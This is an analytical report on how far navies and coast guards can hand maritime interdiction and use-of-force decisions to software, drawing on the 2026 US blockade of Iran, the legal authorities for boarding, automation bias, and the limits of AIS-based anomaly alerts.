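# Delegating interdiction and use-of-force decisions at sea to software

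## What a maritime interdiction involves and where software enters

In a maritime interdiction, a state stops a ship from continuing as those in charge of it intend. The state's forces may order the ship to turn back, divert it to a port, board it, disable its engine, seize it or, at the extreme, destroy it. Coast guards interdict ships that they suspect of smuggling drugs or fishing illegally. Navies also interdict ships in wartime, for instance to enforce a blockade, which closes an enemy's ports to shipping. For most of the practice's history, a sailor spotted the ship, by eye and later by radar, and an officer decided what to do. Software now does a growing share of the spotting, and navies and coast guards are buying more software in the hope of deciding faster as well.

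How much of the decision a state can hand over to software depends on the law in force, the quality of the suspicion, the amount of force involved, and whether anyone still has the time and information to disagree. In one of several cases from 2026, the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, and its forces were still disabling ships in late November, according to CNA's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

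### Flags, sea zones and orders

A ship gets its nationality by registering in a state and flying that state's flag. On the high seas, this flag state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, so a foreign warship needs a special reason to board it. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the peacetime rule and its exceptions. The law of naval warfare, the part of international humanitarian law that governs armed conflict at sea, gives warring states wider powers over merchant ships.

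Establishing a ship's flag can be hard. US Marines boarded a small container ship, the Blue Star III, in April 2026. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Troops Search Containership Suspected of Violating Iran Blockade* (2026), the ship had claimed the flags of both Tanzania and Niue in 2021, had been on the register of Comoros until 2024, and appeared to have no flag by the time of the boarding.

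A state's authority to stop a ship also depends on where the ship is. The coastal state is sovereign in its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast, but it must let foreign ships pass through peacefully. In its exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles, it controls fishing, oil and other resources but has no general power to police passing traffic. The high seas lie beyond that zone and belong to no state.

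Software often learns a ship's identity and position from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio signal that ships broadcast. But the crew controls the transmitter. A vessel can turn the signal off, manipulate it or never transmit at all, as Will Cocos of the satellite-imagery firm Vantor explained in DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific* (2026). Some operators broadcast false coordinates, so that a ship in one part of the ocean appears to be at anchor off a distant coast. The false position can also place the ship in the wrong legal zone, and a program that uses a map to check legal authority would then apply the wrong law.

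Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. They can be stricter than international law but cannot permit what it forbids. Governments keep many of them secret.

### From detection to release

An interdiction starts when a radar, an aircraft or a satellite detects a vessel. Operators identify its type, name and flag, and someone then judges whether its behaviour, history or likely destination makes it suspicious. The crew of a warship or aircraft radios the vessel to ask where it has come from, where it is going and what it carries. If the answers do not satisfy the commanding officer, he or she orders the vessel to stop or change course.

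Many interdictions end there. Military Times' *US Navy destroyer fires on cargo vessel* (2026) reports that US forces turned back 25 commercial vessels in the first week of the blockade. In late July, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported 12 ships redirected, two disabled and two boarded, according to ANI's *US Enforces Full Iran Blockade, Disables Two Ships* (2026).

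The Touska, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship nearly 900 feet long, went through most of the remaining steps on 19 April. The destroyer USS Spruance intercepted it in the Arabian Sea on its way to Bandar Abbas and warned it repeatedly over six hours. The destroyer then told the crew to leave the engine room and fired several rounds into it from its 5-inch gun. Disabling fire like this targets a ship's engine or steering to stop the ship without sinking it. Marines then boarded, and Military Times reported that the ship remained in US custody. Forces often fire warning shots, which are aimed to miss, before disabling fire, but Central Command did not mention any in its account of the Touska. Aircraft can also deliver disabling fire. On 7 November a US military aircraft disabled a commercial vessel that had tried to break the blockade, according to gCaptain's *US Military Says It Disabled Cargo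 Vessel In Gulf Of Oman* (2026).

A boarding team can find out things that sensors cannot. The Marines who boarded the Blue Star III slid down ropes onto its deck, searched it, and let it go once they were satisfied that it would not call in Iran. The search did not bear out the suspicion, and the boarding delayed the ship and presumably frightened its crew.

Software can be used at any of these points. It can flag a contact for attention, classify it (tanker, fishing boat, warship), rank it against other contacts, recommend an action, or carry out the action. The table lists these possible uses beside the people who usually decide. States set their own levels of approval, so the middle column describes common practice rather than a rule. The right-hand column describes what software could do, which goes well beyond its publicly documented uses.

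| Step | Who usually decides | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensor operators | Flag contacts in radar, camera and satellite data |
| Identify | Watch officer, analysts ashore | Classify the ship and match it to earlier images |
| Judge suspicious | Commanding officer or headquarters | Rank ships by track, history and AIS gaps |
| Question by radio | Officer on the bridge | Translate and record the call, recommend questions |
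| Order to stop or divert | Commanding officer, under orders from headquarters | Recommend the order, or transmit it |
| Warn | Commanding officer | Recommend the timing, or broadcast the warning |
| Fire warning shots | Commanding officer, within the rules of engagement | Recommend the shots, calculate the aim, or fire |
| Use disabling fire | Commanding officer, often with permission from above | Classify the parts of the ship, recommend an aim point, or fire |
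| Board | Commanding officer or headquarters; the team leader once on deck | Flag hazards, record evidence |
| Seize or release | Headquarters or government ashore | Compare papers with known records, recommend an outcome |

### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A recommendation system is software that proposes a classification or an action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some automatic ship defences against missiles can already work this way. A boat that navigates itself across the Gulf is an autonomous weapon system only if its software also chooses what to attack.

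Project Maven, the Pentagon's main artificial intelligence programme for targeting, is a working example of the first kind. Its software combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces. In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available forces and presented options to a commander, who chose among them.

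How much an officer decides depends on the workload. Suppose a blockade headquarters runs a program that scores every ship in the Arabian Sea. One cargo ship disappeared from AIS for nine hours and reappeared on a course consistent with a trip to or from Bandar Abbas. The program rates it a probable blockade runner, at 91 per cent, and recommends ordering it to stop and using disabling fire if it doesn't reply within an hour. The officer on duty has sixty such entries to clear in a six-hour watch. Checking one properly takes half an hour, because it requires a radio call, a fresh satellite image and a look at port records. The officer therefore has time to check only twelve and accepts the other forty-eight recommendations unchecked.

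The log will show a human decision for those forty-eight ships, but the outcome for each would have been the same if the program had issued the order directly. A ship whose transmitter had merely broken down could easily be among them. The program counts as a recommendation system for all sixty ships, so a commander can infer little from that label about how much judgement anyone exercised.

The harm also depends on which step the officer approves without scrutiny. Accepting a recommendation to question a ship leads only to a radio call. If someone had accepted a recommendation to fire on the Blue Star III, the shots would have come before the search that cleared the ship.

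The invented officer's workload is plausible. In July 2026, John Babick wrote in the *Future Tech* section of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) website that watchstanders on a destroyer often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, under sustained fatigue. He wants sailors to trust shipboard AI enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. The failure he has in mind is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

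### Uncrewed vessels in service in 2026

About a month into the American campaign against Iran, the Pentagon confirmed that it had sent drone speedboats on patrol, the first time the US government had acknowledged using such craft in an active conflict. The boats are Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), about five metres long, from the Maryland firm BlackSea. A Central Command spokesman told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that they had logged over 450 hours under way and more than 2,200 nautical miles. They therefore averaged roughly five knots, which is fast enough to watch ships but too slow to chase them. The spokesman said they were there to improve awareness of activity in regional waters.

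According to the same report, one GARC had collided with another boat at speed during a military test, and another had broken down in a failed test in the Middle East only weeks before. Hours on patrol are evidence that the boats can stay at sea, but not that they could carry out a stop, which involves closing on a large ship whose master may not cooperate.

The 24-foot Corsair, from the Texas firm Saronic, is another American drone boat. On 8 June one picked up two army aviators after their helicopter crashed off Oman, gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* reported. On 12 July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. Central Command called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*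 (2026).

How much the Corsairs' software decided is unclear. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the boats approached "under autonomous control", but the Central Command statement it quotes does not include this claim. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). Kantor's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* (2026) describes people dispatching and guiding the boat and setting its route and objectives. Even a fully autonomous approach would be weak evidence about interdiction, because a maintenance dock does not move, has no flag to check, and does not require anyone to work out whether it is obeying an order.

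In October the acting US navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier strike group had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel, a first for the navy. According to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the navy had not disclosed which vessel it was or what payload it carried. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that an unnamed source identified it to Bloomberg as the Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre vessel from the contractor Leidos. Reports differ on whether the group left San Diego in late September or on 8 October.

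Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", which hints that the vessel carries guns but does not establish it. Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the navy has not released its current configuration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

Leidos's claims for Seahawk's software are about seamanship. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) lists the company's claims that the vessel follows the international collision regulations, steers around restricted areas, switches to a backup link if the main one fails and keeps to its route without GPS. The vessel does not always steer itself. A navy photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor operating it by local remote control in April.

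### Software that finds and follows ships

Software has taken on more of the early steps than uncrewed vessels have of the later ones. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a September report, quotes a Pentagon official giving that figure for Project Maven's software platform. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said US forces used Maven in the opening strikes on Iran. Central Command told Manson that its AI tools first screen incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on analysis and verification. Manson's report and the Newsmax account both predate the blockade, so neither can show whether anyone uses Maven to choose which ships to stop.

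Vantor's Maritime Sentry, a tool specifically for ships, will supply the US Navy and regional partners, including India's navy, with tracks of "dark" vessels under a 2026 contract with a US Navy research centre. Dark vessels are those that hide or falsify their AIS signal. The tool combines radar and optical satellite images with AIS data and a form of "fingerprinting" that recognises a vessel across sightings by its distinguishing features. The results go into systems that operators already use, such as SeaVision, a US government application for sharing maritime information. Cocos told DefenseScoop that the AI helps operators find what matters faster and does not replace them. This is a vendor's description, and the navy did not answer the outlet's questions. The description also omits how often the flagged ships turn out to be innocent.

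The US Coast Guard has software tools at both ends of the sequence. Its Coastal Sentinel platform merges data from drones, radars and cameras into one display, helps watchstanders detect and track suspicious vessels, translates calls and records notes, according to the service's product page. For boardings, the TRITON application automates reporting and evidence collection, according to MyCG, the service's news site. Those reports and evidence could matter a good deal in a later dispute over what a boarding team found.

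The U.S. Coast Guard also uses Saildrone's wind-driven uncrewed vessels for surveillance. Saildrone says they identify threats in real time and have supported drug and migrant interdictions, a claim about finding ships for crews to stop. The Coast Guard is still doing market research for a more ambitious "detect-to-act" pipeline, meant to connect its ships, aircraft, uncrewed systems and sensors and speed up decisions, according to Shephard's *US Coast Guard pursues solutions to increase maritime domain dominance*.

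There is no public evidence that software has ordered a ship to stop on its own authority or opened fire on one. In the two best-documented cases of the blockade, a crewed destroyer warned and fired on the Touska, and Marines searched the Blue Star III. The published accounts do not include how US forces first picked out either ship, which is the step where software is most likely to have played a part.

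## Finding the legal authority to stop a ship

A warship's right to board a foreign ship on the high seas can come from the flag state's permission, an exception in UNCLOS, another treaty, a UN Security Council resolution or the law of naval warfare. These sources cover different ships and allow boarding teams to do different things, so a recommendation to stop a ship is incomplete until someone can name the authority for it.

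### Authority in peacetime

Consent is the simplest authority. A flag state can allow a foreign navy to board one of its ships, search it or arrest its crew, and it can allow boarding without allowing a search or arrests. Pedrozo (2026), in *Maritime Enforcement Measures Against Sanctioned Tankers and Cargo in Peace and War*, also lists the consent of the ship's master among the peacetime options. Pedrozo teaches at the US Naval War College, and his view matches long-standing American practice. Some other governments hold that only the flag state can consent, because the right being waived belongs to it.

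Without consent, a warship may be able to use the right of visit in Article 110 of UNCLOS. Its officers need reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it really has the same nationality as the warship. They check the ship's papers first and may search further if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to invite it, the warship's state owes compensation for any loss. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified UNCLOS, but the US government treats its navigation rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

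Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* points out that sanctions evasion is not on that list. Drug smuggling isn't either, so a coast guard that suspects a foreign ship on the high seas of smuggling drugs usually has to ask the flag state for permission to stop it.

Closer to land, a coastal state can enforce its own laws. In its territorial sea, it can act against a foreign ship whose passage threatens the state's peace or security, and it can make arrests on board for some crimes, including drug trafficking. In the contiguous zone, which reaches 24 nautical miles from the coast, it can enforce customs, tax, immigration and health rules. In its exclusive economic zone, it can board and arrest ships for illegal fishing, but it must release them promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond.

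Under Article 111, hot pursuit extends these powers out to sea. The coastal state needs good reason to believe that the ship broke its laws, and the chase must begin while the ship is still inside the zone where those laws apply. The pursuers must first signal the ship to stop, from close enough for its crew to see or hear. They may not break off and resume later, and they must give up once the ship reaches another state's territorial sea. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled against Guinea partly because its patrol boats had interrupted their pursuit of a tanker and had not given a valid signal. A good position log could show whether a pursuit was interrupted.

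Some flag states consent to boardings in advance by treaty. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, includes boarding agreements between the United States and several large ship registries, among them Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas. According to Just Security, these agreements let US forces board without asking for separate consent each time. In practice, some of them set a deadline for the flag state to answer a request. Under Liberia's, the United States may board if Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request. The agreements cover weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that deliver them and related materials, but not crude oil.

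The 2005 Protocol to the SUA Convention, a treaty on crimes against shipping, has a similar procedure for terrorism at sea and the transport of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A state that suspects another member's ship asks the flag state to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorise a boarding. Silence counts as a refusal unless the flag state has declared in advance that four hours without a reply counts as permission.

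The Security Council can also authorise boardings that a flag state has not approved. In Resolution 2292 of 2016, it allowed states to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they reasonably suspected the ships of breaking an arms embargo and had first made good-faith efforts to get the flag state's consent. Many resolutions do not authorise such boardings. Resolution 1540, for example, which Just Security cites in support of the Proliferation Security Initiative, declares the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace but gives no one a right to board ships.

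### Authority in armed conflict

Warring states (belligerents) have wider powers at sea, which extend to ships from states outside the conflict (neutrals). Lawyers usually look these powers up in the San Remo Manual of 1994, the Newport Manual of 2023 and the US Navy's Commander's Handbook. The first two are restatements of the law by groups of experts, and none of the three is a treaty.

Enemy merchant ships have the least protection. Under San Remo Rule 135, a belligerent may capture them on the high seas for flying an enemy flag, regardless of cargo or destination. Ships on purely humanitarian missions, small coastal fishing boats and small boats in local trade are exempt.

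Pedrozo writes that a neutral-flagged ship can acquire enemy character, which exposes it to capture. This can happen when, for example, enemy nationals or companies own the ship, the enemy government employs it exclusively, an enemy agent on board directs it, or it flies a flag it has no legal right to fly.

Neutral merchant ships must stop for visit and search when a belligerent warship orders them to. The warship may then check who controls the ship, what it carries and how it is being used. According to the law firm Chalos & Co's *Blockade and Capture*, San Remo Rules 118 to 124 allow this only where there are reasonable grounds to suspect the ship of carrying contraband or running a blockade. Only belligerents have this right, and only during a war. Unlike the peacetime right of visit, it does not require the flag state's consent or one of the grounds in Article 110.

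Contraband means goods destined for the enemy that could be of use in armed conflict. Weapons are absolute contraband. Goods that both soldiers and civilians use, such as fuel, are conditional contraband, and historically a belligerent had to show that they were going to the enemy's military. San Remo Rule 148 also depends on destination, so goods travelling away from the enemy are hard to classify as contraband.

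A blockade applies to every ship, including neutral ones, whatever its cargo. According to Pedrozo, the blockading state must declare the start date, the area and a grace period for neutral ships to leave, and it must notify the states affected. It must have enough force in place to make passage dangerous, and it must treat ships of all flags alike. It may not close off neutral ports or international straits, or impose the blockade solely to starve civilians.

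None of these wartime powers applies in neutral waters. A blockading navy may therefore lack the authority to stop a ship it can see if the ship stays close to a neutral state's coast.

### The blockade of 13 April

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded on 2 March by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which Just Security considers illegal because it cut off neutral ports. On 12 April, CENTCOM's *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026) announced that US forces would stop all traffic entering or leaving Iranian ports from the next morning. The formal notice limited enforcement to the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea east of Hormuz. It left the strait open to neutral ships travelling to or from other countries and let humanitarian cargoes through after inspection.

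This first version was close to a textbook blockade, and Just Security finds it legally sound. It was publicly declared, covered a defined area, applied to ships of every flag and had enough warships to enforce it. Ship trackers counted at least 26 ships that had got past it by 20 April, but a blockade can meet the legal test without stopping every ship, as long as it makes passage dangerous. The seizure of the Touska falls under this version, although the ship's Iranian flag alone would have made it liable to capture.

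Iran called the American operation piracy. Opinio Juris' *A Blockade by the Book* (2026) rejects the charge because the UNCLOS definition of piracy does not cover warships acting under state command. It also cites the SUA Convention and its 2005 Protocol, which exclude the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict.

A better objection is that the war itself was unlawful. Most experts think nothing in the UN Charter justified the initial American use of force, according to a separate Just Security analysis. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes in April as self-defence and as collective self-defence of Israel, according to a post kept by Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). He also argued that the bombing continued an existing conflict and did not start a new war, The Jerusalem Post reported. Slides from the Stockton Center for International Law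 at the Naval War College set out the self-defence case and list blockade and visit and search among the belligerent rights.

James Holmes, who holds the chair of maritime strategy at the Naval War College, told The New York Times that the blockade is probably as legal as the wider military campaign. Many lawyers would separate the legality of the blockade more sharply from that of the campaign. In their view, the law of naval warfare applies because the United States and Iran are in an armed conflict, and it binds both sides no matter who attacked first. Another Just Security article gives the same reason for applying that law here. Congress has not declared war, but international law does not require a declaration.

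Keeping the questions apart lets the officer at sea apply the blockade rules without first judging whether the war is lawful, but it helps the government less. A Just Security essay on blockade and the UN Charter argues that the Charter's ban on force protects all states and has much narrower exceptions than the older law of neutrality. If that is right, a stop that follows every rule in the manuals could still be part of an unlawful use of force.

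### The worldwide extension and the Tifani

Three days into the blockade, US forces claimed much broader authority. In an update that the Navy-led Joint Maritime Information Center circulated to merchant ships (JMIC, 2026), they asserted a belligerent right to visit and search all Iranian vessels, ships suspected of carrying contraband, and ships under active sanctions from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), "regardless of location". OFAC is the part of the US Treasury that lists the people, companies and ships that Americans may not deal with. Raina (2026), in *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare*, examines the claimed right to search neutral ships for contraband anywhere in the world.

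The claim over Iranian ships is the easiest to defend, because the United States doesn't need a blockade to capture enemy ships outside neutral waters. A worldwide blockade would probably fail, since no navy could enforce one everywhere. The contraband claim is sound for weapons bound for Iran but weaker for oil, which the update treated as conditional contraband partly because it contributes to Iran's "war-sustaining economy". Just Security regards that as remarkably broad, since the older rule required evidence that the fuel was going to the military.

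The sanctions claim has the least support. A Treasury listing is an administrative act under American law, and a foreign ship may not have broken any law that applies to it. Just Security notes that the San Remo Manual and the Commander's Handbook do not address sanctioned ships, and that the Newport Manual separates blockades from sanctions enforcement. It concludes that a listing alone cannot create a wartime right to board.

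US forces boarded the tanker Tifani on the night of 20 April between Sri Lanka and Sumatra. Lloyd's List reports that it had loaded at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and had left the Gulf before the United States began to enforce the blockade. Riviera gives the loading date as 5 April, within a 30-day OFAC sanctions waiver that began on 20 March. A program matching ships against the sanctions list would have flagged the Tifani whether or not the waiver covered its cargo.

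The Pentagon described the operation as a "right-of-visit" boarding, the peacetime term, and called the ship stateless and sanctioned. In the same statement, it promised to interdict sanctioned ships supporting Iran "anywhere they operate", as The Signal's *Pentagon* (2026) reported. That promise sounds more like the wartime claim of 16 April. Just Security found no sign that the Pentagon ever clarified which authority it had used.

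The wartime doctrines fit the Tifani's case poorly. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* examines each. The Tifani was far from the closed area and had left before enforcement began, so it had not breached the blockade. Its oil was moving away from Iran, so it was not contraband destined for the enemy. The doctrine of continuous voyage, which lets a belligerent intercept goods travelling to the enemy by an indirect route, has only ever covered inbound cargo.

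Enemy character would have been a stronger wartime argument. If an Iranian company owned the Tifani, or if the ship had no right to the flag it claimed, Pedrozo's criteria could support treating it as an enemy merchant ship. EJIL: Talk! replies that many tankers in this trade have only a commercial link to Iran, which is not enough. Settling the point would require evidence of each ship's ownership and control, and the Pentagon's statement offered none.

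That leaves statelessness, probably the best authority for the boarding. Just Security calls the Tifani Botswana-flagged in some passages and probably stateless in another, noting that the ship had gone by four names and that its current flag was listed as "not known". Lloyd's List also gives the flag as unknown. If the ship had no nationality, any state's warship could have boarded it to check.

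Whether the United States could then keep the ship or its oil is a separate dispute. The Stockton Center's slides cite *Marino-Garcia*, in which a US appeals court held that the United States can exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship with no other connection to the country. On that view, a lawful boarding can lead directly to a seizure under American law. EJIL: Talk! disagrees, on the grounds that breaking one country's sanctions is not a crime that every state may punish. US forces used the same approach two days later on the Majestic X, a tanker reportedly flying a false Guyanese flag. The Pentagon called it stateless, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Forces Board Shadow Tanker in Indian Ocean*.

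When a sanctioned tanker hides its identity, flies a false flag or belongs to an Iranian company, any authority to stop it comes from that fact rather than from the sanctions listing, which only helps an analyst decide where to start looking. A defender of the 16 April update could fairly say that these facts are common among sanctioned tankers and that any of them may justify a stop. Just Security itself accepts that a belligerent may board neutral ships that conceal their identity.

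### The blockade since July

The first blockade ended on 18 June, the day after the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. By then US forces had redirected more than 140 ships, disabled nine and let through over 50 carrying humanitarian aid, according to CENTCOM. The agreement collapsed within weeks, and the blockade resumed on 14 July.

The April notice made any vessel "entering or departing" the closed area without permission subject to capture. The July notice changed this to any vessel "suspected of entering or departing", according to the text quoted by Reuters (2026). The Liberian ship registry, LISCR (2026), passed on a notice with the same wording, which also lets US forces search neutral ships to check that they do not intend to breach the blockade. A program that scores ships on how likely they are to be heading for Iran would produce this kind of suspicion,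 but the notice sets no threshold for how strong the suspicion must be.

US forces kept their worldwide claim over suspected contraband and also claimed authority over ships that get around the blockade by transferring cargo at sea, Lloyd's List's *US to reimpose blockade on Iran* reported in July. On 18 November, Central Command explained that a ship that takes on Iranian cargo from a vessel subject to the blockade may count as evading it, even if the ship has never been near Iran, according to Reuters' *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action*. US forces may stop, board, divert or capture such a ship, or send it to the Iranian port where the cargo was loaded.

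This gives US forces a blockade argument for stopping tankers that have never entered or left the closed area, but the objection raised on EJIL: Talk! to the spring boardings also applies to it. The United States could answer that the receiving ship completes the blockade runner's voyage and so takes part in the breach. The older law gives that answer little support, because the London Declaration of 1909, an unratified code that modern manuals still draw on, allowed capture of an outbound blockade runner only while the blockading force was pursuing it.

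AP's *US military says it disabled another ship* reports that US forces had redirected 158 merchant ships between July and 27 November and had just disabled the Pacific Archer, a Palau-flagged ship that had sailed from Bandar Abbas. It was at least the fifteenth ship they had disabled since April.

### One tanker under four sets of facts

Suppose a program monitoring the Indian Ocean labels the same tanker "sanctioned, AIS off" in four different situations. A US destroyer and an Indian frigate can both reach the tanker. The war with Iran continues, and India is neutral.

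In the first situation, the tanker is carrying Iranian crude to China and has no nationality, because the registry it claims has confirmed in writing that it has no record of the ship. Either warship may stop it and send a team aboard to check its papers. The United States would then claim the power to seize the ship and cargo under its own law, though many foreign lawyers would object. To do the same, the Indian captain would need an Indian law that covered what the tanker had done, and Indian law is unlikely to cover breaking American sanctions.

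Now suppose the tanker is properly registered in Panama, and Panama agrees to let the United States board and inspect it. The destroyer may do both, but it may not take the tanker to Texas, because Panama has not agreed to a seizure. The Indian frigate may not board, because Panama gave permission only to the United States.

In the third situation, Panama refuses permission to board. Under peacetime law, both warships may radio the tanker, follow it, photograph it and report where it goes, but neither may board. The US Treasury can still penalise companies within its reach, and a port state can inspect the ship when it docks. The destroyer's captain may still be able to board, because Panama's refusal does not block a wartime visit and search. The captain would need a suspicion connected to the war, such as evidence that an Iranian company owns the tanker. The missing AIS signal adds a little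 to such a suspicion, but the sanctions listing alone adds nothing.

Finally, suppose the tanker is empty and has sailed on to the Gulf of Oman, where the destroyer's crew establish that it is bound for Kharg Island without permission. The destroyer may stop it, turn it back or capture it, but not in Omani waters, assuming Oman is neutral. It no longer matters whether Panama agrees. If the Americans capture the ship, they must take it to a port under their control for a court to judge the capture. The Indian frigate has no right to enforce the blockade anywhere. An unsanctioned tanker on the same course with its AIS switched on would be just as liable to capture.

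The label was accurate in all four situations. In the first, either warship could board, and in the third, perhaps neither could. An officer who saw only the label could not tell these situations apart.

### What software can check and what a person must decide

Much of the missing information is on record, and software can look it up faster than a tired watch officer can. The table lists the main items. The IMO number in the first row is a seven-digit identifier that stays with a ship's hull for life, even when the ship's name and flag change.

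| Input | How software could check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Match the IMO number against national registries | Records lag, some registries are fake, and only the flag state can confirm |
| Position | Compare radar and satellite fixes with charts of the sea zones | AIS positions may be false, and states dispute some boundaries |
| Treaty or boarding agreement | Look up the parties, the dates and the offences or cargoes covered | The agreement may still require a request and a waiting period |
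| Security Council resolution | Look up the area, the cargo and the expiry date | States may read the wording differently |
| Blockade notice | Compare the ship's course with the area and terms in force that day | The terms change, and a ship can broadcast a false destination |
| Sanctions listing | Match the ship against the current list | A correct match gives no right to board |

Software could also compare ships' papers. An advisory of 28 October called for neutral ships near Hormuz to have PDF copies of their registry certificate, bill of lading, last port clearance and next berth booking ready, according to Gulf News' *US enforces blockade of Iranian ports as regional threat level hits 'severe'* (2026). A program can check in seconds whether these documents match each other and the ship's track, but someone still has to ask the registry or the port whether they are genuine.

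Other inputs are legal judgements, and the most important is whether an armed conflict exists. The US president has insisted that the war with Iran "militarily is effectively over", AP reports, while US forces maintain a blockade that would have no legal basis in peacetime. To justify its strikes on suspected drug boats, the US government has also claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but most outside lawyers reject the claim. A government has to take a position on such questions, on legal advice, and defend it, because no database contains the answers.

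A person also has to choose which authority a stop relies on. The Tifani boarding could have rested on statelessness, contraband or enemy character, and the choice affects how much force the boarding team may use, what may happen to the cargo and which court hears the owner's complaint. If a program picks whichever authority best fits the data, the government may have to defend a legal claim it never meant to make. For the same reason, a person should judge enemy character and whether a cargo has a military destination. Software can assemble the ownership records, but the manuals give no formula for weighing them.

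A lawyer or commander should enter the legal authority for a stop before the program can recommend one, and the entry should expire unless somebody renews it. In 2026, for example, the blockade ended on 18 June and resumed on 14 July. A program left on its wartime settings would have kept recommending captures during the 26 days when there was no blockade.

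## When a software alert justifies suspicion

The authority for a stop determines what kind of fact would justify it, but the officer still needs a reason to think that fact holds for the ship ahead. If the authority is statelessness, for instance, the officer needs some indication that the ship has no valid flag. Increasingly, that indication is a software alert, which may mean only that the ship's signal disappeared for a few hours.

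### How strong the suspicion must be

Article 110 of UNCLOS requires a "reasonable ground for suspecting" one of the situations it lists, but sets no percentage for how likely that situation must be. A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) examined the phrase in May 2026, in a case about the supertanker Heroic Idun.

In August 2022 the tanker was waiting near Nigeria's Akpo oil terminal when a vessel identifying itself as the Nigerian navy approached, according to Courthouse News' *Maritime court criticizes illegal seizure of oil tanker*. The tanker left and raised a piracy alarm, which proved false. Nigerian officials then asked Equatorial Guinea by WhatsApp to stop the tanker, which they suspected of loading crude without approval and supplying fuel illegally. About 60 hours later, an Equatoguinean naval vessel found the tanker drifting off São Tomé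 and Príncipe, ordered it to port and said it had "orders to shoot", according to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (2026).

Equatorial Guinea defended the seizure as an anti-piracy operation, arguing that a tanker stealing oil might be refuelling pirate boats. ITLOS (2026) rejected this argument because the messages described oil theft and mentioned no act against another ship. A false piracy alarm did not make the tanker a pirate ship either. The suspicion has to concern a specific legal ground for boarding, not just wrongdoing in general.

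The judges also read the "adequate grounds" required to seize a ship for piracy as a stricter test than the one for boarding. It requires corroboration, though not conclusive proof. Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries during the 60 hours, and its captain had chosen not to inspect the ship first. The judges thought a navy should normally visit a ship before seizing it, because a visit is less intrusive, although UNCLOS does not strictly require one.

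The judges noted that a state relying on an exception to freedom of navigation generally has to prove the facts that support it. *“Good Reasons to Believe” as a Justification for Hot Pursuit Against Vessels* (Bouzidi, 2025) treats hot pursuit as another such exception. A navy should therefore expect to defend its reasons and cannot leave the shipowner to disprove them.

Visit and search in wartime also requires reasonable grounds for suspicion. Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, a belligerent may capture a neutral-flagged ship if the search leaves reasonable grounds to suspect that it has enemy character. Reasonable suspicion can therefore be enough to capture a ship in wartime, whereas a peacetime seizure for piracy also requires corroboration.

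### How software picks out a ship

Most anomaly detection starts with AIS messages, which also give a ship's speed and course. A program compares each message with the one before. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026), a preprint, describes four such checks, which flag an implausible speed, a jump farther than the ship could have travelled, an abnormally long silence, and a turn too sharp for the ship. A ship that fails two or more checks at once counts as a composite anomaly. Other programs learn the usual routes from past traffic and flag ships that depart from them.

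Satellite radar can find ships that transmit nothing. Software picks out bright spots on the sea, estimates where each AIS-transmitting ship was when the satellite passed, and matches the spots to those ships. Any spot left over is a possible dark vessel. The matching can easily go wrong. A tanker at 14 knots covers about 13 kilometres in half an hour, so an AIS report that old may fit several spots. Radar also displaces moving ships in the image, often by a few hundred metres.

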